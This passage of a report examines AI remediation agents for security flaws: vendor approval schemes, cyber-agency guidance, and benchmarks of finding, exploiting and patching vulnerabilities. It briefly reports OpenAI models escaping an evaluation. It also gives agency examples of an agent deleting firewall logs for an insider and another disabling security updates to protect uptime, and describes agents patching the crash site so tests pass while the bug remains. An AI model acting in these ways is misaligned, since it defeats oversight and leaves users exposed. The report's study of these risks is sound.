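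Cogent also suggests Level 4 or 5 for development systems, 3 or 4 for staging and test systems, 3 for internal production systems, and 2 or 3 for production systems that customers use. The hospital's newsletter server would therefore be at Level 3 and the patient portal at Level 2 or 3. People apply the fix themselves at both levels, so Cogent doesn't suggest automatic fixes for production systems, although it advertises a path to self-healing infrastructure.

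A second set of suggestions bases the level on the type of change. Configuration changes get Level 3 or 4 because staff can reverse them, standard patches get Level 2 or 3 because they are sometimes irreversible, and architectural changes get Level 2. The sample screen in Cogent's *Autonomy, built for real environments*, a later version of the scheme, shows a similar division of work. The agent turns on a second login factor for 28 accounts on its own, but needs approval to patch 12 production servers that must go offline for the update.

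### Permission for each action

A product can automate some actions and require approval for others. Agent Val, for example, tests live machines without approval but needs it to apply fixes. Qualys also leaves every decision to accept a risk to the customer's team. Marking a flaw as acceptable wouldn't break a server, but an agent allowed to do so could leave the hospital open to attack without anyone having decided to take that risk.

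For source code, the usual boundary is the pull request, a proposed change that waits for someone to review and merge it. In August 2026 the software company Harness launched agents that find flaws, pick out the exploitable ones, draft and validate fixes, and open pull requests for developers to approve, according to SC Media's *Harness launches AI agents to find and fix software vulnerabilities* (2026). Another Harness agent watches for newly disclosed flaws and is meant to offer a validated fix within minutes, but the flaw remains until a developer has read and merged the fix and someone has deployed it.

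AWS's *Remediate a penetration test finding* uses the word "automatic" for the same arrangement. Once the customer enables remediation in the AWS console, the agent starts work on a fix as soon as it confirms a flaw, then opens a pull request or produces a file of changes to download. By the four stages above, this is still a system that prepares fixes for approval.

Even opening a pull request can do harm. If the thumbnail project's repository is public, anyone can read a pull request that describes the flaw, and attackers could exploit it before the next release. For public GitHub repositories, AWS therefore attaches the suggested change privately to the finding, and the developer applies it by hand.

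Whether a fix needs approval before deployment often depends on the machine it will change. Mondoo, another security company, lets customers choose which systems require approval, and on those the agent prepares a change and then waits for approval. The software company Atlassian describes a workflow that begins with a dispatcher, a program that sorts vulnerability tickets before the working day. It determines which tickets are eligible for an automated fix, which to group together and which need human judgment. This sorting deserves as much scrutiny as the fixes, because if the dispatcher classifies the portal's update as routine, the person who would have objected may never see it.

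AWS also distinguishes fast, reversible mitigations from durable fixes. Continuum can apply the mitigations within limits the customer sets, and it routes the fixes through the customer's existing process. For example, a system could block picture uploads to the portal at three in the morning and leave the new library version for the operations team to install. The block is easy to lift, but patients can't send in X-rays while it is in place.

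### Agent Sara's waves and rings

Qualys goes further with Agent Sara, which it described in August 2026 as the agent that carries out remediation. In Qualys' *Zero-Day Remediation Meets Operational Resiliency*, Agent Sara sorts the backlog into four waves:

- **Easy Fixes** are patches that Qualys rates as highly reliable. Agent Sara deploys these without approval.
- **Connectivity-Sensitive** fixes affect systems on which much of the network depends, so their order needs care.
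- **Operational Risk** fixes wait for closer validation because a failure would disrupt the business.
- **Beyond Patching** covers exposures that need something other than a patch, such as a configuration change, removal of the software or isolation of the machine.

The waves group fixes, and the rings group the machines that receive them. An easy fix goes first to a pilot group, then to Ring 1, Ring 2 and finally all remaining machines, and Agent Sara is supposed to check the results before each expansion. At the hospital, a browser update might start on ten computers in the IT office and reach the wards last.

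The decision to skip approval is based on Qualys's Patch Reliability Score. A model uses deployment data, software makers' notices and users' reports to rate each patch's reliability as high or low. The score is available as soon as a patch comes out and changes as evidence arrives, so the first rating relies on very little experience with that patch, just when the pressure to install it is greatest. If the rating turns low during a rollout, the system pauses. Qualys also prepares a rollback before each deployment and triggers it if a machine starts to behave unexpectedly.

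Qualys and Cogent disagree about which changes are safest to automate. Qualys considers well-tested vendor patches the easy case, while Cogent ranks standard patches below configuration changes because patches can be harder to undo. Both have a point, since a patch that thousands of organisations have installed is less likely to fail, but a bad configuration change is easier to reverse. A customer with good backups should probably favour Qualys's reasoning, and one that can't restore a machine quickly should follow Cogent's.

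Rollback also has limits. Removing a bad patch restores the old program and its vulnerability, but it doesn't restore the appointments that patients couldn't book while the portal was down. AWS promises rollback paths for Continuum only "where feasible".

Qualys sells Agent Val and Agent Sara as parts of one continuous loop. In one document, Qualys promises that people approve every remediation decision, but another describes patches that deploy autonomously. The documents may cover different products or settings, but a hospital that buys both agents should find out which rule applies when Agent Val passes a confirmed flaw to Agent Sara.

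### What national cyber agencies advise

The main official document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced its release on 1 May. The agencies recommend starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and expanding access and autonomy in phases. They also recommend using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand them and when to withdraw autonomy after failures.

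The agencies want human approval for actions that have high impact or are hard to reverse, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Cogent's scheme could conflict with this advice at Level 5, where the log includes "policy adjustments made by system based on outcomes". A buyer should ask whether those adjustments can include changes to the approval rules.

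In one of the agencies' examples, an organisation lets an update agent write anywhere on its computers. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting evidence that investigators might need. Requiring approval for patches might not have helped, since the patch was legitimate. The agencies' other safeguards are more useful here: giving the agent only the permissions its task requires, preventing it from writing to logs, and having a person review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. In another example, an agent meant to maximise uptime switches off security updates because they cause restarts.

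The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree before an action with moderate stakes, and adding a human approver when the stakes are high. Agreement is weaker evidence if the agents all use the same model, because they may all make the same mistake.

In July, after OpenAI's models had escaped from an evaluation, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to increase autonomy "only as confidence and assurance measures mature". In August, the directorate (2026) recommended that people review, approve and monitor agents' actions.

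Anyone who sells or buys automatic remediation would find it difficult to follow the joint guidance literally. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and a change to a hospital's patient portal is clearly neither. Yet CISA, which helped to write the guidance, also sets federal agencies three-day deadlines for the most dangerous flaws. A team that can easily approve one urgent patch in three days may not be able to approve two hundred in the same time.

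### When to remove a gate

Published criteria for moving to the next stage are vague. AWS relies on the customer's confidence. Cogent warns against moving to Level 3 or beyond before checking that the system's research and ticket routing are accurate, but doesn't specify how accurate they should be. The cyber agencies call for evaluation but don't set a pass mark. Qualys has a definite rule for Agent Sara, but it is a test of the patch, not the agent, so it can't show whether Agent Sara sorts fixes into the right waves.

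Cogent suggests a confidence threshold for individual actions, such as 95%, above which the system proceeds and below which it asks a person. This is a sensible way to divide work, but it depends on how well the system's confidence predicts its accuracy. Even if the two match, about one in twenty actions just above the threshold will be wrong.

In practice, then, a customer will probably look at the record. Suppose the hospital has applied *n* fixes in a row and none has failed. If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

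(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A higher failure rate is still possible, but it would produce a clean record of that length less than one time in twenty.

| Fixes in a row without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at ten fixes a week |
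|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 2 weeks |
| 60 | 5% | 6 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 30 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost 6 years |

A month or two of good results therefore proves little. A single failure in 300 cases raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. The hospital would then need about 470 cases in total, with no second failure, to support a rate below 1%, which could still mean nearly ten failures per thousand fixes.

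These figures also assume that the cases are independent. If the hospital installs one browser update on 300 identical computers, it has tested one patch, not 300. Qualys reports 40 million fully autonomous patch deployments in a year, with few rollbacks, but the number of different patches must be far smaller. The bound also assumes that staff notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles.

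When people approve each fix, they reject or correct some of the bad ones, so the number of outages doesn't show how many the system would cause on its own. The hospital should instead count how often reviewers had to reject or change a proposal, and add the failures they missed. Cogent logs human edits and approval times, so its customers should be able to do this. They should also start a new count after a major change to the system, such as a new model, because 300 good fixes with one model are weaker evidence about its successor. AWS designed Continuum, for example, to adopt new models as they appear.

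### Why easy early cases mislead

Vendors and agencies all advise customers to start with low-risk work. This limits the damage from early mistakes, but the resulting track record consists mostly of cases that were unlikely to fail.

Suppose that 295 of the hospital's 300 fixes are browser updates, with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and five are changes to the portal, with a true failure rate of 10%. The chance that all 300 succeed is 0.999²⁹⁵ × 0.9⁵, or about 44%. The hospital could easily see no failures and conclude that the failure rate is below 1%, which is correct for this mix of work because the average rate is under 0.3%. But if it then lets the system change the portal without approval, one portal change in ten will fail. Five portal changes without a failure rule out only failure rates above 45%.

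The remedy is to count cases separately for each class of action and system, and to promote each class on its own record. This is slow for the systems that matter most. A hospital may change its portal only 30 times a year, so it would need ten years to collect 300 cases. It could use evidence from other hospitals or rehearse changes on a copy of the portal, but the value of either depends on how similar those systems are to its own portal.

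Staged rollout has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If a patch causes no trouble on 50 pilot machines, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still about 6%, or 600 machines in a fleet of 10,000. Qualys recommends moving from the least critical machines to the most critical, so the pilot group is the least like the machines where a failure would do the most harm. Including a few spare machines set up like the critical ones would make the pilot more informative.

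### Whether to keep a person in the middle

Xint, a company that sells AI-written patches, makes one of the best arguments for continued review. Its product finds vulnerabilities and proposes fixes, but deliberately has no button that opens a pull request. Leano (2026) explains in *Xint's Auto-Remediation Approach* that engineers have to copy the fix into the code themselves, which makes them look at it. They then deploy the change and rerun the original exploit.

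Leano's main reason is that an outside system often can't test its own patches properly. It needs a working copy of the customer's build environment, which would take manual setup about 90% of the time. Many codebases also contain tests that already fail, some unpredictably, so the system can't easily tell whether its patch broke anything, though a developer who knows the program often can at a glance. Techstrong Learning's *Should You Allow Fully Autonomous AI Remediation?*, a webinar that Xint sponsored in November 2026, adds that a small patch in one place can cause trouble elsewhere in a complex system.

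Xint's test results support human review less strongly than its argument does. In initial tests, about 80% of its patches worked, and Leano reports that the rest neither fixed the flaw nor caused new problems. Rerunning the exploit automatically would catch that kind of failure. But Xint doesn't say how many patches it tested, and showing that a patch causes no new problems is much harder than showing that it stops an exploit.

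Erez Metula, a penetration tester with twenty years' experience, objects to AWS's enforce mode for other reasons. In *Learn Mode and Enforce Mode Are Sold in the Same Breath*, Metula (2026) welcomes agents that propose fixes but would never let them act alone on production systems, because a person remains responsible for the result and only people understand the business risk. Metula also warns about agents running exploits on live systems. That warning doesn't apply to Continuum's work on code vulnerabilities, where the exploits run in a sandbox, although its separate penetration-testing service does attack deployed applications. The point about responsibility is stronger, but it doesn't settle how closely a person must supervise, since people can be responsible for an automatic system without approving each action, as the hospital's managers are for its fire doors.

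The main arguments for automatic action are speed and volume. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers' agents found a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images. In TechNadu's *Vulnerabilities Can Be Found in Minutes*, Eric Doerr of the security company Tenable argues that manual defence can't keep up with discovery at this pace, but also calls unchecked autonomy dangerous. Volume is a problem even when reviewers are efficient. At Xint's figure of up to 30 minutes of human time per fix, a thousand fixes could take 500 hours, or more than twelve weeks of one engineer's work.

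Qualys supports the argument from speed by claiming that attackers now begin to exploit flaws an average of seven days before a patch is available. This is a better argument for automatic mitigation than for automatic patching, because even a system that needs no approval can't install a patch that doesn't exist yet.

AWS has proposed replacing some approvals with proofs. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes AWS Greenlight, a service that AWS released in preview on 1 December. Customers write rules for their agents, and the service uses mathematical logic to verify that the agents can't break them. For example, a rule might forbid a patching agent to delete a database. A proof covers situations that nobody thought to test. But a proof that an agent stays within its limits doesn't show that its patch is semantically correct, and a careless customer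 can leave out an important rule.

Xint and Qualys are partly discussing different jobs. Xint's argument is about new code in complicated programs, where a reviewer may know things that no test covers. Qualys mostly deploys patches that other companies wrote and tested, and an administrator adds little by approving yet another browser update. They disagree most about exposed, critical production systems like the portal.

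That disagreement depends on whether waiting for approval would do more harm than review prevents, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose approval takes 12 hours, the chance of a successful attack on the portal in that time is 0.5%, and a break-in would do as much harm as 20 outages. The expected harm from waiting is then 0.005 × 20, or 0.1 outages. If 4% of fixes would take the portal down and reviewers catch half of those, review prevents only 0.02 outages per fix on average, so the hospital should let the system act. On the newsletter server, where the chance of an attack might be 0.001%, waiting adds almost no risk and review is worthwhile.

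This is the opposite of Cogent's advice, which allows less autonomy on systems that customers use. That advice accounts for the harm from a bad fix, but not the harm from a late one. The result depends heavily on the delay. If the hospital could approve the portal's fix within an hour, waiting would do about as much harm as 0.008 outages, and review would again be the better choice. Xint's 30 minutes covers human work but not the wait before it starts, and a request that arrives on Friday evening may wait until Monday.

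## Tests of finding and proving vulnerabilities

In a controlled test, researchers already know where the flaws are, so they can count the ones a system misses. A hospital can't do this with its own software because a missed flaw looks the same as no flaw. Controlled tests are therefore the best evidence on how often a system can prove a real flaw.

### A contest without human help

The largest test of whole systems was the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*. They include contest organisers and members of three finalist teams, so they had unusually good records but also an interest in the contest's reputation. The finalists' systems ran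 for about 143 hours on 53 tasks built from real open-source programs in C and Java. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second.

Some tasks gave the systems a whole program to search, and others a recent change to one. The scored tasks contained 63 known flaws. The organisers had created most of these themselves, modelled on old flaws, so that no language model could have read the answers during training. Points reflected how much work a correct submission would save a developer:

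| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| PoC that makes the program fail | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on an alert from a static analyser | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle linking all findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

Judges ran each patch against the PoCs from all seven teams, which is a harder test than rerunning the system's own PoC. Late submissions earned as little as half the points. Wrong submissions reduced a team's score, but a system that was right half the time lost only 6% of its points for that task. Volunteer maintainers would probably want a larger penalty, because they would have to review the wrong submissions.

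DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). A customer who ran only one of them would probably have found fewer flaws. In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Some older accounts give 77% and 61% for the final because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number. The systems also found real, unplanted flaws. DARPA counted 18 soon after the final, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

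DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task, which its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines as the cost of one success of any type, including a PoC or a correct verdict on an alert. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched. A single system's cost to fix a flaw would be lower than $8,300, since the teams duplicated each other's work, but certainly higher than $152.

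The final ranking reflected the systems' reliability as much as their skill. Team Atlanta, a group from universities and Samsung, won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to system failures. Building the network analyser Wireshark required about a terabyte of disk space, which probably contributed to two teams' systems stopping partway through the contest. Another system ran out of memory and never recovered.

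To test how much of this work needed AI, Zhang and colleagues also ran ordinary fuzzers, without a language model, on the same programs under laboratory conditions. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws. They found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow complicated formats. Six of the finalists' systems each proved between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzers couldn't, for a total of 22 different flaws. For 15 of these, the task had directed the system to a recent code change. The language models therefore helped most when something narrowed the search or when an input had to follow a complicated format. The 86% fairly measures the pooled systems' performance, but over half of the flaws didn't require a language model.

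After the final, DARPA offered the teams up to $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but they first had to adapt their systems to handle a wider range of inputs and write readable reports. Theori, which came third, now sells its system as Xint, whose makers argue for keeping engineers involved in every fix.

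The underlying models have also improved greatly. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), rate published evidence on real software by the share of an agent's results that prove correct. By that measure, agents working without human help first matched experts at finding and validating flaws in August 2025, and models that anyone can download did so in October 2026. In November, GPT-6 Sol scored 78% on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a test of finding and patching bugs, at an average cost of $1.34 per test. The tasks differ from DARPA's, so the costs aren't directly comparable, but a single general-purpose model can now do work for which the finalists built elaborate systems.

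### Reproducing a flaw and finding one

Researchers can rerun a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic marking, whenever a new model appears, unlike a contest final, which happens once. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service for open-source software. In the main task, an agent receives the code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, and has to write a proof of concept (PoC).

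The marking program runs each PoC on the versions from before and after the fix. To pass, the PoC must crash only the earlier version. If a picture crashes both versions of the thumbnail library, either it triggers another flaw or the official fix is incomplete. In these tests and a wider search of 431 projects, Wang and colleagues' agents found 34 previously unknown flaws and 18 incomplete patches.

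The benchmark has four levels of help. At level 0, the agent gets only the code. Level 1, the main task, adds the description, and level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed. Level 3 also supplies the official patch, which puts the agent in the position of an attacker studying a published fix that some users haven't installed yet.

The best level 1 score that Wang and colleagues report is 22.0%, by GPT-5 with extended reasoning, but that figure is badly out of date as the state of the art. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that the level is now saturated, meaning that the top scores are too close together to tell systems apart. depthfirst sells security agents and would like buyers to look at other tests, but its argument doesn't depend on that interest. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) noted sceptics' observation that GPT-5.5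 equalled Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely. Such a tie could mean that the models are equally capable or that the tests are too easy to separate them.

Level 1 is a partial test, because the description gives the agent the flaw's type, cause and approximate location. CyberGym-E2E, published by Shi and colleagues in June 2026, removes this help and covers the whole sequence from finding a flaw to writing a patch that passes the project's own tests. It contains 920 flaws from 139 projects. In the end-to-end setting, the agent gets only the code and the means to build it. In the patch-only setting, it starts with a PoC and a crash report. Each attempt was limited to 90 minutes and, except in the last row, $10.

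| Model | Patch only | Proved a flaw | Proved and patched a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5* | 82.3% | 24.9% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex* | 58.5% | 30.2% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro* | 77.6% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% |

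*On an earlier set of 615 flaws.

Finding and proving the flaw is the difficult part. In 97% of cases where GPT-5.4 had a working PoC, it then produced a patch that passed the checks. Models have also improved faster at finding and proving flaws than at patching them. The best patch-only score rose by about five percentage points between the two generations of models, while the best end-to-end score almost tripled. Passing these checks doesn't guarantee that a patch is semantically correct, as later audits of patches for the AI Cyber Challenge's flaws showed.

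The final row shows that a low score can reflect a spending limit rather than the limit of a model's ability. Opus 4.6 costs more to run than its rivals, and its end-to-end score rose from 37.9% to 62.6% when Shi and colleagues lifted the spending limit.

An agent can also succeed end to end without fixing the flaw the researchers had in mind. GPT-5.4 fixed some flaw in 65.9% of tasks, but the known one in only 22.2%. The programs contained other vulnerabilities, and an agent could stop after finding one. Shi and colleagues count any proven flaw as a success, which is reasonable because fixing it makes the program safer. But the hospital would care whether the agent had found the flaw that an attacker was about to use, and one success per program is little evidence of that. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers instruct agents to find as many flaws as they can.

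Because the flaws are historical, a model might have read about them in training. Shi and colleagues compared each model's scores on flaws disclosed before and after its training ended. Opus 4.5 scored about the same on both, 19.4% and 18.8%. GPT-5.2 scored 21.7% on the older flaws and 13.0% on the newer ones. That gap was not statistically significant, but it is too large to dismiss.

### Flaws that cause no crash

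Both versions of CyberGym rely on sanitizers, so a flaw counts only if it makes the program crash. Neither would include the flaw that let patients see one another's appointments. *BountyBench* (by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025, who are unrelated to the group that studied DARPA's contest) includes flaws of this type. It recreates 25 real systems containing 40 flaws for which organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. One flaw let a customer of Lunary, an AI developer platform, delete another customer's project because the program never checked who owned it.

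Marking such a flaw takes more preparation than watching for a crash. For Lunary, the researchers wrote an exploit, a patch that adds the missing check, and a program that looks in the database to see whether the project has gone. They also wrote tests to confirm that the rest of the service still worked. Agents then faced three tasks. They had to detect a flaw without any hint, exploit a flaw after reading the full report on it, or patch it. A detection counted if the exploit worked on the current system and failed on a version in which the researchers had fixed a known flaw. Eight agents had up to three attempts at each task, and four of them make the most useful comparison:

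| Model and agent software | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high in OpenAI's Codex CLI | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| o3-high in the researchers' own agent | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking in the researchers' own agent | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

Patching looks much easier than exploiting in the first and third rows, but not in the other two, which use the same or nearly the same models. Codex CLI and Claude Code are commercial programming tools with built-in ways to read and edit files, which help with patches but not necessarily with attacks. Codex CLI with o3-high also refused on safety grounds 14.1% of the time, which could have lowered its exploit score. The advantage of defence over attack in these results is therefore partly due to good coding software. The models date from early 2025, so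 the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but a buyer should still ask which agent software produced a model's result.

AXE, a research system from Drexel University and Virginia Commonwealth University, tries to confirm reports of suspected flaws in web applications, a narrower job that is closer to what a security team wants from exploit validation. In *AXE*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give the system the suspected type of weakness, its location in the source code, the code itself and a running copy of the application. One agent plans the attack, a second looks up information in the code and a third carries out the plan. A separate program then checks whether the attack had its intended effect, such as reading a database without permission. If it didn't, the first agent plans a different attack.

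Sajadi and colleagues tested AXE with GPT-4o on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical web flaws from 2024. In the latest version of their paper, AXE confirmed 25% of the flaws in one run and 30% (12 of 40) in five. Without the source code and the report's details, it confirmed 10% in five runs. A single agent with the same information as AXE reached 17.5%, so information made more difference than dividing the work among agents. Eleven of the 12 successes came with instructions that worked again in a fresh environment.

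The researchers worked out the locations by hand from patches, advisories and public exploits, so AXE started with better clues than most reports contain. This helped it reach 30%, but it was limited by GPT-4o, an old model. Doroshenko lists GPT-5.5 at 93.1% on CVE-Bench with a single attempt per flaw. The two tests may have given the models different amounts of help, but a validation tool built on a current model should do far better than AXE did.

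### What a failed attempt means

A successful exploit is strong evidence that a flaw is real, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the flaw is harmless. Every flaw in CVE-Bench is exploitable, so each time AXE failed on that benchmark, it missed a real vulnerability.

Suppose the hospital's scanners report 100 suspected flaws, of which 50 are exploitable. A validation tool confirms 30% of the exploitable flaws and never confirms a false alarm. It therefore confirms 15 flaws and leaves 85 unconfirmed, of which 35 are exploitable and 50 are false alarms. Failing validation lowers the probability that a flaw is exploitable only from 50% to about 41%. If the hospital followed Mandiant's advice to discard findings that fail in the sandbox, it would discard 35 exploitable flaws.

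In general, if a share *p* of the suspected flaws is exploitable and the tool proves a share *s* of those, with no false confirmations, the chance that an unconfirmed flaw is exploitable is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

| Share exploitable before the test | Tool proves 30% | Tool proves 60% | Tool proves 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 7% |
| 80% | 74% | 62% | 22% |

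Better tools therefore make failure more informative. But the success rate in the formula should be the tool's rate on the hospital's own software, for the type of flaw in question. A tool that proves 93% of the flaws in a benchmark might prove very few in an unusual medical records system. The hospital would then overestimate its safety if it used the right-hand column.

Five runs of AXE confirmed 30% of the flaws. If each run had an independent 25% chance of success on every flaw, five runs would have confirmed 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. AXE failed every time on most of the flaws it failed on once, so a fifth failure gave little information beyond the first. Shi and colleagues saw the same pattern in CyberGym-E2E, where agents tended to repeat their mistakes. When the researchers told Opus 4.5 why its first attempt had failed, a second attempt raised its overall success rate from 34.1% to 41.2%.

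AXE's failure to exploit a reported flaw is weak evidence that the flaw can't be exploited. Sajadi and colleagues examined 25 of AXE's 28 failures and often found more than one cause, so the counts below overlap. In 15 failures, AXE had misunderstood the flaw, and in two of those it wrongly declared that nobody could exploit it. In 11, it attacked the wrong part of the application. In 11, it had not met some condition, such as logging in with the right role or switching on a feature. None of these mistakes has any bearing on whether a competent attacker would succeed. Sajadi and colleagues conclude that an unconfirmed report should stay in the queue for manual review.

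A system can discard a proof of concept (PoC) that works. In the AI Cyber Challenge, one planted flaw crashed the program only on the second run of the same input. Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers ran each PoC 100 times by default, but some systems discarded a valid PoC after running it once without a crash. Another flaw was detectable only with a particular sanitizer, and only one team handled it correctly.

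The contest also tested systems on false reports, which the benchmarks above leave out. It gave them 13 alerts from static analysers, eight real and five false. Three teams relied mainly on PoCs, and their systems called an alert real if it matched a PoC but never called one false. Two teams that let a language model judge the alerts got 10 and 9 of the 13 right. Thirteen alerts are too few for a firm comparison, but the difficulty of dismissing false alerts applies to exploit validation in general. It can identify real flaws to handle first, but someone still has to decide what to do with the remaining alerts.

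Confirmations can also be wrong. Team Atlanta's system matched genuine PoCs to two of the five false alerts. Each PoC proved a different flaw from the one in the alert. Even a low rate of such errors matters when most suspected flaws are false. If 100 of 1,000 suspected flaws are exploitable, a tool that proves 30% of those and wrongly confirms 2% of the others will produce 30 true confirmations and 18 false ones. If a hospital let confirmed findings trigger automatic fixes, more than a third of those fixes would be responses to false alarms.

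A failed attack is more informative in revalidation after a fix, because the same PoC worked shortly before. If nothing except the fix has changed, a tester can rule out a wrong address or a missing login, so the failure is good evidence that the fix blocks this attack.

### What the tests leave out

The large benchmarks contain the flaws that are easiest to grade. Wang and colleagues restricted CyberGym to memory errors because these are common among serious vulnerabilities and sanitizers can detect them reliably. Its flaws also come from OSS-Fuzz, so all of them are ones a fuzzer could trigger. Missing permission checks, errors that depend on precise timing and most web flaws need another grading method. BountyBench shows that this is possible, but adding a system or task took up to tens of hours of manual work, which is why it has only 40 flaws, compared with CyberGym's 1,507.

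None of these tests measures whether an attack would succeed against an organisation's live systems, because researchers run the programs in containers. As in any sandbox test, a flaw can look more dangerous than it is if a firewall would have stopped the attack, or less dangerous if the live system has a risky feature that the test copy lacks.

On a benchmark, researchers can count how many known flaws an agent proves. In real software, nobody knows how many flaws the agent missed, so Lbath and colleagues instead measure how many of its reports are correct. An agent could do well on one measure and badly on the other, for instance by reporting only the few flaws it finds easiest to prove. Lbath and colleagues use benchmark results, including those for DARPA's planted flaws, only to supplement evidence from real software. They also note that a benchmark score doesn't show how much of the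 work people would still have to do.

Flaws in business logic, where the program works as written but its rules allow abuse, are the hardest to include in tests. Suppose the hospital takes a deposit for some appointments, and a patient who cancels one in two browser windows receives two refunds. Nothing crashes, no private record leaks, and the patient is entitled to make each request. An agent could easily reproduce the double refund, but it would recognise a flaw only if it knew or guessed that the hospital is supposed to refund each deposit once.

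## Tests of whether AI-written fixes work

In CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.4 fixed 97% of the flaws it had proved, counting a patch as a fix if it stopped the PoC and passed the project's own tests. When other researchers applied stricter checks to patches that had passed simple ones like these, they found that roughly 15% to 45% of the patches were wrong, depending on the study.

### A crash in one place, a mistake in another

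*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a flaw in mruby, a small implementation of the programming language Ruby. In mruby, a compiler translates a program into simpler instructions, and a virtual machine (a program that imitates a processor) carries them out. Both must use the same convention for passing arguments, the values given to a function. The compiler stores up to 14 arguments separately but packs 15 or more into a single list.

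The flaw, CVE-2022-1276, is a counting mistake in the compiler. One kind of assignment passes two extra values with the ordinary arguments, so the compiler should start packing the values into a list at 13 ordinary arguments. One line of code sets this limit correctly, but a later line uses 14. Given exactly 13 ordinary arguments, the compiler doesn't pack the 15 values into a list. The virtual machine handles a count of 15 as if they were packed, so it treats an ordinary value as the list's address and reads memory that it shouldn't.

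mruby's developers corrected the number in the compiler. An AI agent, whose crash report named only functions in the virtual machine, added a check there instead: before unpacking a list, make sure it is a list. The PoC stopped crashing the program, but the compiler still made the same mistake. The virtual machine has several routines that read arguments, and the agent had guarded only one, so a similar assignment to part of an array still caused the bad read. Worse, if the first argument happens to be a list, it passes the agent's check. The virtual machine then unpacks that list as if it held all the arguments, and the program computes a wrong answer without any error message.

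To find out how often agents patch near the crash, Shen and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, an older set of 300 patching tasks. Codex stopped the PoC in 97.3% of them. In 81%, its patch changed a function on the crash stack, the list of functions active when the program crashed. That is often the right place, but in 92 of the tasks the developers had made their fix somewhere else. In 64% of those 92, Codex still changed a function on the crash stack and stopped the PoC. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives, so 64% isn't an error rate, but rerunning the PoC alone can't show which ones are valid.

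### How PatchBench tests a patch

Shen and colleagues published PatchBench in September 2026. It has 213 tasks from 32 open-source projects in C and C++. Each task gives an agent the code, a PoC, a sanitizer's crash report, and commands to build the program and rerun the PoC.

The researchers chose only flaws whose developers had made the fix outside the crash stack. They also compared the functions active when the program first reaches the place of the fix, *F*ₚ, with those active at the crash, *F*꜀:

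overlap = |*F*ₚ ∩ *F*꜀| / |*F*ₚ ∪ *F*꜀|

If each set has ten functions and they share four, the overlap is 4 out of 16 distinct functions, or 0.25. Shen and colleagues kept only flaws with an overlap of at most 0.5, so an agent usually can't find the mistake from the crash report alone.

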